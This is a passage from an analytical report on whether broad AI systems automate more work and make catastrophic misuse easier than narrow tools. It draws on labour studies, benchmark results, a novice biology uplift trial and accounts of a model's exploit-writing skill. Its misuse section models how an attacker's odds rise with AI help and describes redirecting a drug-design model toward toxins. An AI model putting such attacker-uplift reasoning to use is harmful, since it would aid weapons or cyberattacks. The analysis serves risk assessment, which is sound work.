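| Waymo's car | Cleaning, charging, trips outside its area | No | Not yet measured |

All of these tools are narrow, so differences in breadth can't explain why some removed far more work than others. Differences in autonomy are a more likely explanation. If Waymo's car needed a driver ready to take over, it could still drive the same kinds of routes, but Waymo would have to pay the driver. Researchers could test this explanation with some radiology tools, because a few AI devices, such as IDx-DR, are already cleared to work without a doctor reading the image.

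The second half of the rule, that narrow tools otherwise only change jobs, understates their effects. Desktop publishing put typesetters out of work, and robots reduced employment across whole commuting zones. The share of a job that a machine takes over does not determine what happens to employment. The number of weavers grew after machines took over 98% of the labour in each yard of cloth, while most jobs for young telephone operators disappeared even though other operators still had work. The effect of partial automation depends largely on how much more customers buy and on whether another occupation takes over the remaining tasks.

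### Was narrowness the reason for the slow pace?

Mechanical telephone switching dates from 1889, but AT&T did not finish installing it until 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) attributes the delay partly to the equipment, which was no better than manual operation on cost or performance when AT&T first tested it in the 1900s. The company also had to change much of its business around the switchboard, including its telephones, directories, numbering, billing and staff. Preparing one exchange usually took two to three years.

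Automatic telephone switching then spread slowly to small towns because it saved little money there. An exchange with 10 subscribers has 45 possible connections between pairs, and one with 10,000 has about 50 million, so manual switching became unwieldy in large cities long before it did in small ones.

Regulation is a less convincing explanation in this case. Feigenbaum and Gross think the rules on balance encouraged automation, because AT&T could use investment in new equipment to justify higher prices, although limits on its return on capital might have weakened its interest in saving money. AT&T also had plenty of capital and made its own equipment.

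Narrow technologies can spread quickly when little else has to change. Feigenbaum and Gross mention hybrid seed corn, which farmers adopted fast where it suited local conditions because they did not have to farm differently. Software that flags suspicious card payments can similarly fit into a bank's existing process. In these examples, the speed of adoption depends more on how the task connects to the work around it than on how broad the tool is.

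The other cases involve different obstacles. Automatic elevators existed by 1900, but Americans took about five decades to feel comfortable in them, so public trust probably mattered. Radiology software needs regulatory clearance, and it also loses accuracy in new hospitals and covers few findings. Google Translate needed no clearance, capital or reorganisation by its users, yet there were still many translators a decade later. The quality of its output and the work it left undone are more likely explanations than regulation or cost.

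A broader system might have removed some of these obstacles. It could have answered enquiries as well as connected calls, or read every kind of scan instead of a few. But it would still have needed new telephones in every home, and a hospital might still have required a doctor's signature. These cases can't show how much of the delay was due to narrowness, because none includes a general system working under the same rules and with the same accuracy and autonomy as the narrow tool.

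Narrowness more clearly helped people find other work, because a dial exchange could not do the work of a typist or waitress. But this also depended on employers wanting more typists and waitresses. Feigenbaum and Gross found that job losses outweighed new openings in cities dominated by manufacturing and in places where the Great Depression had weakened demand.

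## Do broader AI systems automate more work in practice?

General-purpose models can do a large share of the short written tasks in most occupations, and most software developers use them every day. Their effects on finished output and employment have so far been much smaller than one would expect from their test results. Most of this evidence does not compare general-purpose models with narrow tools, so it shows more about what broad systems do than about how much their breadth contributes.

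### Success on single tasks

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 language models on written examples of more than 6,000 tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. Workers with relevant experience gave the answers more than 60,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9. A 7 means a manager would accept the answer without changes, an 8 means it is as good as an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better.

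Across all the models, 60% of answers scored at least a 7, 50% at least an 8 and 27% a 9. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the share of the best models' answers that needed no changes rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

Success rates varied surprisingly little across 22 groups of occupations, from 49.8% for legal work to 69.0% for installation, maintenance and repair. The test covered only work that a model can deliver as text, so the repair figure doesn't include physical repairs. A narrow tool for reviewing contracts might have done well on some of the legal tasks but would have failed almost everything else.

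Mertens and colleagues chose tasks that suit language models, keeping only those in the catalogue on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model would save at least 10% of the time. Answers could be no longer than 700 words, and each prompt contained all the necessary information. In a real office, finding that information is often a large part of the job. The success rates therefore apply to self-contained written work, which is only part of what people are paid to do.

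The study's title refers to two ways automation could spread. In a "crashing wave", models go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on one narrow set of tasks after another. In a "rising tide", they gradually get better at almost everything. The results looked like a rising tide, because models from 2025 did better than models from 2023 and 2024 by similar amounts on short and long tasks, and in most groups of occupations. Workers would have more warning in a rising tide than in a crashing wave, but switching from one kind of written work to another would give them little protection.

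Reliability was a bigger problem than range. Throughout the period, the best models reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of about five minutes or less. If progress continued at the same pace, success rates would reach 88% to 97% by 2030, depending on task length. Mertens and colleagues treat this as a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, where length is the time a skilled person takes. METR records how long people take on each task and fits a curve to the model's success rate at each length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This curve is much like the agent characteristic curve, with human working time as the measure of difficulty.

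METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). METR later found that its method had overestimated some recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026, it estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering and research, and a horizon for such work does not carry over to other kinds. Mertens and colleagues fitted the same type of curve to their own tasks:

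success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α + β·log₁₀T))),

where T is the time a person needs, α sets the height of the curve and β sets how steeply it falls. They estimated β at −0.27 for the O*NET tasks and −1.08 for METR's data. The table applies both slopes to an imaginary model that completes 60% of one-hour tasks.

| Time a person needs | Success rate with the O*NET slope | Success rate with METR's slope |
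|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 66% | 82% |
| 1 hour | 60% | 60% |
| 10 hours | 53% | 34% |
| 100 hours | 47% | 15% |

A small improvement lengthens the horizon far more on the flatter curve. If a better model raised α by 0.27, the longest task it could do at any given success rate would become ten times as long with the O*NET slope, but only 1.8 times as long with METR's. The flatter slope explains how task lengths in the O*NET data could double every 2.7 months while success rates rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates.

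They looked for errors that might have made their curve too flat. Mistakes in the reported task times could explain the flatness only if they were implausibly large, and removing the shortest tasks from METR's data hardly changed its slope. They think the type of work is a more likely cause. METR's tasks are relatively deterministic, such as finding a subtle bug, whereas O*NET tasks are often open-ended and draw on a wider mix of knowledge. A longer horizon is evidence of a higher capability level, and perhaps of readiness for more autonomy, but it is evidence of breadth only if it appears in several kinds of work.

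### Why models fail at whole projects

AI systems did much worse on tests of complete projects than on tests of single tasks. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) notes that AI systems matched or beat professionals nearly half the time on GDPval, a 2025 test of work from 44 American occupations. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 freelance projects, including video games, building designs and data analysis. The best agent completed about six of them (2.5%) in October 2025.

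Most of the projects came from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork, who supplied the client's instructions, the input files and their finished work. The work had taken them a median of 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compared each agent's work with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. Agents have improved considerably since then, as METR's horizons suggest, so the 2.5% is a poor guide to what current agents can do. The gap between the project and task results still needs an explanation, because both date from about the same time.

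Task length can explain only a little of it. On the curve Mertens and colleagues fitted to all their models, the success rate is about 56% for tasks that take a person 11.5 hours. If the answer has to be as good as an average worker's, the rate is still about 46%.

A client may reject a whole project because one part is wrong. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each part right 90% of the time will complete a 20-part project without error only about 12% of the time. The same agent would score 90% on a test of single tasks.

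The projects also required more kinds of ability. The O*NET tasks needed only a short written answer, while a freelancer might have to open a set of drawings, edit a video and deliver a three-dimensional model. Mazeika and colleagues point out that earlier tests concentrated on software, research and writing, where models are relatively strong, and that these fields make up a much smaller share of real freelance work than of those tests. The visual weakness in the Hendrycks profile would matter a great deal for design projects but hardly at all for a memo.

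Even the Remote Labor Index leaves out some of the harder parts of freelancing. It excludes projects that require physical work or contact with other people, because Mazeika and colleagues could not standardise them.

### How widely do people use these systems?

Estimates of AI use depend heavily on whether surveys ask firms or workers. The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI, and 3.7% said yes in September 2023, according to the policy group Employ America. The share later rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in the Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (both 2026). The Bureau changed its question in November 2025, so part of the increase since 2023 may come from the new wording.

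Surveys cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that nearly 50% of American workers used AI by 2025. Surveys of firms can miss some of this use because workers may use a chatbot without their employer counting it as the firm's use of AI. Most firms are also small, so a survey that gives every firm equal weight can miss a large share of the workforce. In software, AI use is close to universal. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which over 70% of developers reported using AI daily.

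Firms with general AI systems do not necessarily use them for many things. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in manufacturing and the information economy. Two-thirds of the managers used AI daily or several times a week, but their firms used an average of only 2.2 of the six types of AI application on the questionnaire.

The Anthropic Economic Index matches requests to Claude with tasks in the O*NET catalogue, and separates requests in which Claude does the task from those in which it helps a person do it. More recent editions also include requests that companies' own software sends to Claude. The index can show that people in an occupation bring some of their tasks to Claude, but not how much of the job Claude takes over. It also covers only one company's products.

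AI use is much less widespread in poorer countries. In the International Monetary Fund working paper *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, Fan and Nguyen (2026) find little sign that it is spreading beyond a small group of professionals in developing economies. They identify the lack of English as an official language as one obstacle. They estimate that the time AI currently saves worldwide is worth $2.7 trillion, or 3.4% of GDP. They call this figure indicative, and it measures time saved rather than additional output.

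### More code, but not much more software

The difference between saving time and producing more is clearest in software development, where people have adopted AI the most. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from one year earlier.

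The developers used three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents write and edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents work on assignments alone. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three.

| Stage of production | Output compared with similar developers without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
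| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 times |

The effect shrinks at each stage because people still have to decide what to build, review the changes and prepare the software for release. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the AI's output and human effort is 0.25. This is close to the 0.3 Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy, which makes their small estimates of AI's effect on output more plausible.

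Demirer and colleagues also counted new applications and their users on four large marketplaces, including Apple's App Store. More new applications appeared on most of them, but total use in the first three months after launch did not increase on any. Either the additional applications are not very good, or customers take time to find them. The data don't cover software that companies build for themselves, which may have improved.

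He et al. followed a software company whose chief technology officer gave engineers a year, starting in June 2025, to double the number of pull requests they each merged. The company paid for AI coding tools without limits. By April 2026, pull requests per active developer had reached 2.09 times their earlier level.

Some of that increase would have occurred without AI. The main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46, based on comparing each developer's output before and after adopting AI and allowing for company-wide trends. Other methods gave smaller and less certain effects. The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Monthly spending on the main coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026.

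Code review became a bottleneck. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company then automated much of the reviewing too. The share of pull requests that got an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. People also commented on a smaller share of pull requests.

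Developers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which suggests that quality did not collapse, although defects can take longer to appear. The case illustrates how automation can extend to the task that is holding up production. A tool that could only write code would have left all the extra reviewing to people.

### Fewer jobs for young workers?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues examined American payroll records up to June 2026 and found no widespread displacement of workers by AI. Large-scale displacement should have reduced employment in the occupations where AI can do most of the tasks. Employment in their sample had instead grown by about 6% since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

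Young workers did much worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the 40% of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Most of this gap came from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they use it mainly as an aid.

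Economists disagree about how much of this gap is due to AI. Harvard's David Deming, in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), says that hiring of junior workers began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out, and he suspects remote work. Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the diagnosis flawed when the published estimate of the gap was 16%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remained after they adjusted for remote work and interest rates and excluded technology firms. But it shrank when they adjusted for education, and it is smaller in national surveys. They describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of AI's effect.

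Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for an effect of AI on graduate employment in the summer of 2026, because they thought that year might be the first with enough AI use at work to detect one. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. According to Reporter.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη «σκοτώνει» θέσεις εργασίας για τους αποφοίτους πανεπιστημίων;*, the rate for graduates aged 22 to 25 was 7.3%, higher than a year earlier but within the normal range. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking for one did not change the conclusion.

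These findings can be consistent with the payroll records. If a graduate fails to get a programming job and becomes a shop manager, employment in an exposed occupation is lower but unemployment is no higher. Fairlie and Wu also used a household survey that could miss a moderate effect, because according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues it is too imprecise for narrow groups of workers. The payroll data are more precise but over-represent large firms and exposed occupations. A moderate reduction in hiring for some first jobs seems more likely than no effect or a general loss of work for graduates.

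Rost and Stephany tested how managers choose between AI and a junior employee. They asked each manager to imagine a lasting need for more staff to do entry-level work. Some managers read that the work was standardised, while others read that it was complex and required judgement and knowledge of the context. Managers were less willing to use AI in place of a new employee when the work was complex, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. They expected AI to reduce hiring of both entry-level and experienced workers over the next two years, with a smaller reduction for experienced workers.

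New jobs may also take longer to appear than job losses. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues this from American employment data going back to 1978, separating existing firms from those that enter each year. An early study could record cuts at existing firms before new firms have had time to grow.

### Does adoption or capability set the pace?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the speed of automation depends mainly on adoption. Developers first have to turn a better model into a useful product. People then have to learn to use it, and firms have to reorganise their work around it, while regulators restrict it where mistakes are dangerous. They compare this to electric motors, which did little for factory productivity for decades, until owners redesigned their factories. They accept that more general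 methods make it easier to apply computers to new tasks, but they don't expect this to make organisations change much faster.

Recent adoption data partly contradict them. Nearly half of American workers began using generative AI within about three years of ChatGPT's release, without waiting for their employers to build anything. A general product that runs in a web browser avoids much of the installation work that slowed earlier technologies. AT&T usually needed two to three years to prepare a telephone exchange for mechanical switching, while the company that He and colleagues studied doubled its developers' output in ten months.

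Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such comparisons exaggerate adoption by counting users, because many people use AI for only a small part of their working time. The figure of 2.2 types of application per German firm supports this, and so does the Census figure, which implies that nearly four in five American firms still did not use AI. The company in He and colleagues' study was also an unusually favourable case, and even there the gains in older code were small. Access to AI has spread quickly, but firms have been slower to reorganise work around it.

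Limited capability has also held back automation. A client could not have relied on an agent that failed at 97.5% of freelance projects, whatever changes it made to its management. Models that reach 80% reliability only on five-minute tasks also need people to check most of their work, which takes time and reduces the benefit of reorganising. Some of what looks like slow adoption may therefore be a sensible response to unreliable systems, in which case better models would speed up adoption as well as extend what can be automated.

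### How much of this is due to breadth?

None of these studies isolates the effect of breadth. Mertens and colleagues compare models by size and release date, but newer models are usually broader, more skilled and more autonomous all at once. The employment studies compare occupations by exposure, meaning how many of their tasks AI could do. Workers in every occupation have access to much the same models, so these studies don't compare broader models with narrower ones.

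A general capability score doesn't solve the problem either. Zhu found that such a score gives a reasonable first guess at a model's results on tests of professional work, but a model can raise its score by getting better at the same kinds of task, without becoming broader. Predicting test results is also different from predicting how many working hours a firm will cut.

The three generations of coding tools come closest to a comparison of breadth. Demirer and colleagues' estimates are consistent with autocomplete helping only with writing code, while agents also work on later stages, such as preparing pull requests. Autocomplete raised releases by 10%, and interactive agents raised them by another 20%. Covering more stages may have helped, as the bottleneck argument predicts. But the agents were also more capable and needed fewer approvals, and all three tools worked only on software.

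A simple example shows why breadth might matter more for projects than for tasks. Suppose two models both score 80% on a test of single tasks, drawn equally from ten kinds. The first model succeeds 80% of the time at every kind, while the second always succeeds at eight kinds and always fails at the other two. If every project requires five different kinds of task, and the first model's errors are independent, it will complete 33% of projects. The second will complete only 22%, because it fails every project that includes a kind of task it can't do.

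An employer might still automate more work with the uneven model. The employer could give it the 22% of projects that avoid its gaps and trust the results, but would have to check every project from the even model to find the 33% that were right. Greater breadth would then lead to more automation only once the model was also reliable. Researchers could test this by giving the same projects to models with similar average scores but different ability profiles, and recording how much of the work employers accept without checking.

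## Does breadth make catastrophic misuse easier?

A narrow tool is enough for catastrophic misuse if it supplies the one ability an attacker lacks. An attacker who lacks several gains more from a general system, which can help with all of them. Most of the evidence comes from general-purpose models that became more capable, so it shows more about how capability level affects misuse than about how breadth does.

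### How people could misuse narrow tools

In 2022, researchers showed how easily a drug-discovery model could be misused. The model normally avoided toxic molecules. When the researchers changed its objective to favour toxicity, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of drug-design methods, some were known chemical weapons and others were predicted to be even more toxic.

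The researchers did not make any of the molecules, so the experiment shows only that the model was easy to redirect, as the review points out. An attacker would still have had to produce and use a substance without the model's help.

Biological design tools, such as AlphaFold, raise a similar concern. They learn from biological data, such as protein sequences and structures, rather than ordinary text. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* explains that such models can replace some laboratory trial and error with predictions, and that a model that helps develop a treatment may also help cause harm. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, treats them as a different kind of threat from language models. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes how the research institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think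 tank, built an index that evaluates the risks of these tools.

The word "narrow" can be misleading when applied to AI-enabled biological tools as a group. Smith, Rose and colleagues, in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk from AI-enabled biological tools*, describe the tools as narrow but highly capable, and argue that they could help at several steps in developing a weapon. Someone with a collection of narrow tools might therefore get some of the benefits of breadth, but only if they knew how to run the tools and combine the results. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reported steady, incremental progress in its spring 2026 survey of the field.

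Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that expertise in a single dangerous field is enough for a disaster. Because AI systems' abilities are uneven, it predicts that the first society-wide risks will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre elsewhere. It concedes, though, that loss of control depends on AGI.

This argument is convincing for an expert who wants to design a new biological weapon, since the expert already has the other skills. But some of the essay's examples involve a narrow skill rather than a narrow tool, and a broad system can be dangerous mainly because of what it can do in one field. One example is helping non-experts build a radiological weapon, who would probably need help with many different things. Another is the excessive flattery of GPT-4o, which is a general-purpose model.

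Some harmful uses of narrow tools don't involve weapons, so a list of dangerous narrow tools should cover more than chemistry and biology. Narrow tools are well suited to manipulation, because developers can collect plenty of feedback from people and human psychology changes too slowly to make the data out of date. A campaign could use such a tool to spread propaganda, or an interest group could use a stronger version to manipulate a few officials. Narrow surveillance tools could also help a small group stay in power, since the group needs fewer loyal people if machines do more of the work of control. These scenarios are speculative, and people may learn to recognise manipulation or use software that detects it.

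### Help with one step or with every step

Suppose a harmful project has five steps, an attacker has a 30% chance of completing each, and failure at any step ends the project. If the steps are independent, the attacker's overall chance is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. A broad assistant that raises every step to 60% multiplies that chance by 2⁵, or 32, to 7.8%. A narrow tool that raises one step to 95% roughly triples the original chance, to 0.77%. The broad assistant helps the attacker more overall, even though it is much less reliable than the narrow tool at the step they both cover.

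The result reverses if one step is hard enough. The table compares the original project with one where the hardest step has a 1% chance of success and one where that step is impossible without the narrow tool. The other four steps start with a 30% chance in all three.

| Help available | Hardest step starts at 30% | Starts at 1% | Starts at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24% | 0.008% | 0% |
| Broad assistant that doubles the chance at every step | 7.8% | 0.26% | 0% |
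| Narrow tool that raises the hardest step to 95% | 0.77% | 0.77% | 0.77% |
| Both | 12.3% | 12.3% | 12.3% |

With these numbers, the narrow tool adds more than the broad assistant whenever the attacker's initial chance of completing the hardest step is below about 3%. If that step is impossible without the narrow tool, the broad assistant adds nothing unless the attacker also has the tool.

The attacker's own skill matters for the same reason. An expert might have a 90% chance of succeeding at each of four steps and a 1% chance at the fifth, for an overall chance of 0.66%. A narrow tool that raised the fifth step to 95% would increase the overall chance to 62%. A broad assistant that raised each of the four easy steps to 95% and doubled the fifth to 2% would increase it only to 1.6%. Breadth is therefore most valuable to people who are mediocre at everything, who greatly outnumber experts.

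The 32-fold increase depends on the steps being independent, but in practice the same people tend to succeed at several of them. In the extreme case, the same 30% of attackers would succeed at every step. The overall chance of success would then be 30%, and an assistant that raised it to 60% would only double it.

Repeated attempts also reduce the advantage. If the attacker could try each independent step five times, the overall chance of success would be about 40% without help and 95% with the broad assistant, which is 2.4 times as high. But not every step allows this, because a failed attempt may use up scarce materials or attract attention.

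### General systems that run narrow tools

Specialised scientific software is often hard for outsiders to use because they have to choose the right program, prepare its input and judge whether the output makes sense. If a general agent can do this work, an unskilled user gets both the depth of the narrow tool and the breadth of the assistant, as in the last row of the table. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a briefing from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, discusses this combination and describes biological tools as components of increasingly automated research.

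An evaluator who tests the agent and the tools separately could underestimate what they can do together. Combining them also takes less work if the agent can read the tools' instructions, because nobody has to build a special interface for each one. It is unclear how much this helps a novice in biology, since the agent may run a program correctly but misjudge its output, and a novice would not notice.

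Computer security provides some evidence that general systems can help people without specialist training. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a general-purpose model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. The model reads a program's code, runs the program and uses ordinary debugging tools to test suspected flaws. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked it to look for serious flaws overnight, and by morning it had produced a complete, working attack. This is an anecdote without a success rate, and professional engineers are not typical novices.

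Security researchers already had narrow tools for finding flaws, including fuzzers, which feed a program random input and check for crashes. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in video software, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times. The general model evidently detected something the narrow tools could not. But Anthropic chose this example, which does not show how many flaws fuzzers find that the model misses.

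### Does dangerous knowledge come with general ability?

If general capability is a single ability, dangerous knowledge should rise with it. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined this for 26 chat models. They used principal component analysis to combine 12 ordinary benchmarks into one capability score, which accounted for 70.8% of the variance, and compared it with results on a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

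General capability correlated with scores on the hazardous-knowledge test at −0.88 for biology, −0.81 for chemistry and −0.86 for cybersecurity. The correlations are negative because Ren and colleagues reversed the scoring, so that models scored higher for knowing less. More capable models therefore tended to have more hazardous knowledge. The general capability component accounts for 70.8% of the variance in the benchmarks that make it up, which implies a typical correlation with them of about √0.708 = 0.84. Hazardous knowledge was thus about as closely tied to general capability as performance on an ordinary school or reasoning test.

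The correlations with the computing power used in training were just as strong, so size may explain much of the pattern, as it may for the general factor. All the models were general-purpose, so the study compares more capable models with less capable ones, not broad systems with narrow ones.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives newer results for 13 models that anyone can download, including the company's own, Beam. It uses four biology tests with reference scores based on human experts. On three of them, a model gets credit for a question only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones. The fourth requires written answers.

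| Test | Expert reference | Best model | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| General molecular biology | 33% | Kimi K3, 59.3% | 48.5% (8th) |
| Advanced research problems | 14% | Kimi K3, 47.9% | 37.9% (8th) |
| Practical virology | 21.1% | GLM-5.2, 56.4% | 52.0% (joint 3rd) |
| Laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens | 31% | Beam, 61.0% | 61.0% (1st) |

All 13 models exceeded the expert reference on the pathogen test, scoring between 48.3% and 61%. None of them is a virology tool, and Reflection AI built Beam mainly for coding, reasoning and work done by agents. This is good evidence that broad training gives models dangerous knowledge even when the developer has other aims. Developers can try to remove such knowledge, and the section "Can narrower systems give the benefits with less risk?" covers those attempts.

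The ranking is less consistent. Beam came first on pathogens but eighth in general biology. Kimi K3 led both general biology tests but came behind Beam in virology. A general biology score may therefore be a poor guide to which model knows most about the dangerous parts of biology. But the pathogen test has only 100 questions, so a different set of similar questions could easily change a score by five points. That test also counted refusals as wrong answers, so a model may have scored low because it refused questions it could have answered.

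Reflection AI cautions that none of these tests measures whether a model improves anyone's work in a laboratory. Measuring that uplift requires an experiment with people, because a model can outperform a virologist on questions about how a procedure should go and still be unable to explain to a beginner why it went wrong.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them five tasks that resemble the work of producing a virus. The participants had eight weeks, a fully equipped laboratory and as many attempts as they liked, but were taught only safety and how to use language models.

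The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to have ordinary internet access and 77 to have the internet plus the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their usual safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests), so refusals were less likely to hide what the models could do. The people judging the results did not know which group each participant was in.

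The main measure was completion of all three core tasks. Four people with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group, who worked without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, but so few people succeeded that the result is consistent with a large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate.

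Other measures were more favourable to the models. The group with models had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. In one basic task, 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and this difference was statistically significant among participants who attended nearly every session. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

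A later analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that models make success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The researchers chose this analysis after seeing that success was rare, so it is weaker evidence than the main measure. Together, the results suggest that these models give novices a modest benefit and are unlikely to give them a very large one.

The trial also suggests that the five-step example exaggerates how gains multiply. If models had made success 1.42 times as likely on each of three independent tasks, completing all three would have been about 2.9 times as likely. The combined analysis put that figure at only 1.32. One reason is that the group with models was less likely to finish one of the core tasks, and modest help with the other tasks could not make up for it. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for routine work, but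 they often made mistakes in this core task, which required more specialised analysis.

Participants also had trouble getting good answers. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Between weeks two and eight, participants with models came to think the models were helping them less, while those without increasingly believed that models would have helped.

Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, and the best models have improved greatly since, so the results are a poor estimate of what a current model adds. They are still a good reason not to infer uplift from test scores. The researchers also gave participants a laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. The trial can't show whether models help with the rest of a harmful project, where a broad assistant might be most useful. It also had no group with only a narrow biological tool, so it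 does not compare breadth with depth.

The *System Card* for Mythos Preview (2026) judges the risk of catastrophe from known chemical and biological weapons to be "very low but not negligible", much the same as for Anthropic's earlier models. This is a developer's opinion of its own product, and it takes the company's safeguards into account. It suggests that a large gain in general capability does not automatically increase every kind of danger by the same amount.

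### Where did Mythos Preview's cyber skill come from?

The dangerous skills of general-purpose models have grown most visibly in cybersecurity. In one Anthropic experiment, models tried to turn flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already fixed into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, while the later model Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

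Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for this skill. They say it emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. If they are right, a general model can gain a dangerous skill as a by-product of commercial work on something else.

The rival explanation is that Anthropic did train the model on attacks. Computer attacks are nearly ideal for reinforcement learning, because there is a vast amount of public software to practise on and a program can check at once whether an attack worked. Anthropic already had the tools to train models to write software, and its safety tests could have supplied exercises. The scores also fit this explanation, since the model improved most in cybersecurity, substantially in software engineering and less in most other areas, whereas making a model larger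 usually improves it more evenly.

Anthropic's account deserves more weight because the company knows how it trained the model, while the rival explanation is inferred from published scores. But outsiders can't check the company's statement. Its system card describes the training data only in general terms, so the fact that it doesn't mention cyber training proves little. The word "explicitly" also leaves open the possibility that the model could have learned security skills from ordinary programming exercises, which may include finding and fixing security flaws.

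The scores also don't show whether Anthropic trained for cybersecurity. Cybersecurity would improve more than other skills if it had, but the same might happen if better programming carried over to the most closely related skill. Such transfer is plausible, since practice in mathematics made small models much better at programming in experiments by Huan and Yin.

The two explanations have different consequences for policy. If the skill was a by-product, each better programming model will have more of it. If it came from deliberate training, others could add it to smaller and cheaper models, so it might spread faster. Similar jumps could occur in other fields where a computer can check the result, though less easily in biology, where checking may take weeks in a laboratory.

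Neither explanation supports the idea that breadth alone produced the skill. Even in Anthropic's account, the skill came mostly from coding and reasoning, not from knowledge of law or medicine. If it was instead trained deliberately, that training would still have started from a general model that could already program well.

### How large was the jump?

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into an index. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap, but Epoch considers Mythos Preview much better at turning a known flaw into an attack.

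The seven-month lead is measured against the trend in cyber skill itself. A model that was ahead of trend in every skill would also be ahead on this index, and Anthropic reports that the general capability of Mythos Preview rose faster than its previous trend. The lead is therefore good evidence of a large advance, but it can't show that cyber skill advanced more than the model's other skills.

Epoch AI is less sure that the model was much better than its predecessors at finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws at 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use to organisations that searched their own software, so the increase may reflect more searching rather than a more capable model.

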